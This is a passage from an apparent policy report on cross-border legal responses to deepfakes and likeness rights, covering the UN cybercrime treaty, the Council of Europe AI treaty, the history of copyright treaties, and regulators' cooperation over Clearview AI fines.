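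The UN treaty also requires countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Canadian and South Korean offences of distributing or creating a fake would qualify, but the American federal offence covering fakes of adults would not. Human rights groups and technology companies object that the same powers could help authoritarian governments pursue their critics. A country may refuse a request that it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but this protection depends on the country choosing to use it.

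The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. It requires governments to adopt transparency measures, including ones for identifying AI-generated content, but leaves each country considerable freedom over how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies. It sets up no court where a victim could complain.

### Why likeness has no treaty of its own

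Copyright has had an international treaty, the Berne Convention, since 1886. Under Berne and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, a country must protect foreign authors and give them certain minimum rights. In 1996, governments extended these shared principles to the internet through two treaties. Dinwoodie points out that the 1996 treaties were neither comprehensive nor detailed. They worked because the countries agreed on the basics, and because national takedown laws gave platforms a reason to run procedures that applied across borders.

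In trademark disputes, non-binding recommendations from 2001 similarly gave courts common principles for deciding when an online use of a trademark affects their country. A separate procedure lets a trademark owner recover a domain name registered in bad faith without first working out which country's court has jurisdiction.

Countries share no such starting point for a face or a voice, which American law treats largely as property and European law treats as part of a person's dignity. Even experts on cross-border disputes disagree about whether to classify the rights involved as intellectual property. Dinwoodie notes that the American Law Institute's principles on intellectual property cover publicity rights, while a parallel European project deliberately left them out.

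Because of this difference, treaty negotiators would have to decide whether a person can sell the right, whether heirs inherit it, and whether it protects people whose likeness has no commercial value. For performers, existing treaties mainly protect performances and recordings of them. They may not cover a system that produces a new song in a singer's voice if the output copies no recording.

An agreement limited to sexual fakes would be easier, since many countries already punish distributing them. The UN treaty contains the beginnings of such an agreement. An agreement on adverts, satire and political speech would have to overcome the disagreement over platform rules that has divided Europe and the United States.

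### Cooperation among data regulators

Privacy regulators have cooperated more closely than courts. A 1981 Council of Europe convention requires its roughly 55 members to designate authorities that help each other, though neither the United States nor China is a member. British and Australian regulators investigated Clearview jointly from 2020, and several Canadian regulators also did so among themselves. This cooperation works well in the period before a decision, and it means that each regulator does not have to gather the same evidence.

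After fining a company abroad, a regulator needs help notifying it and collecting the money. In 2025, three years after the fine, Guido Scorza of Italy's data protection authority said he was working with the FTC to notify Clearview officially of the Italian decision, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. A US law from 2006 allows the FTC to share information with foreign agencies and assist their investigations, but it does not make an Italian fine enforceable in the United States. The agency's priorities have also changed. In August 2025 its chairman warned American technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy European or British rules might break US law.
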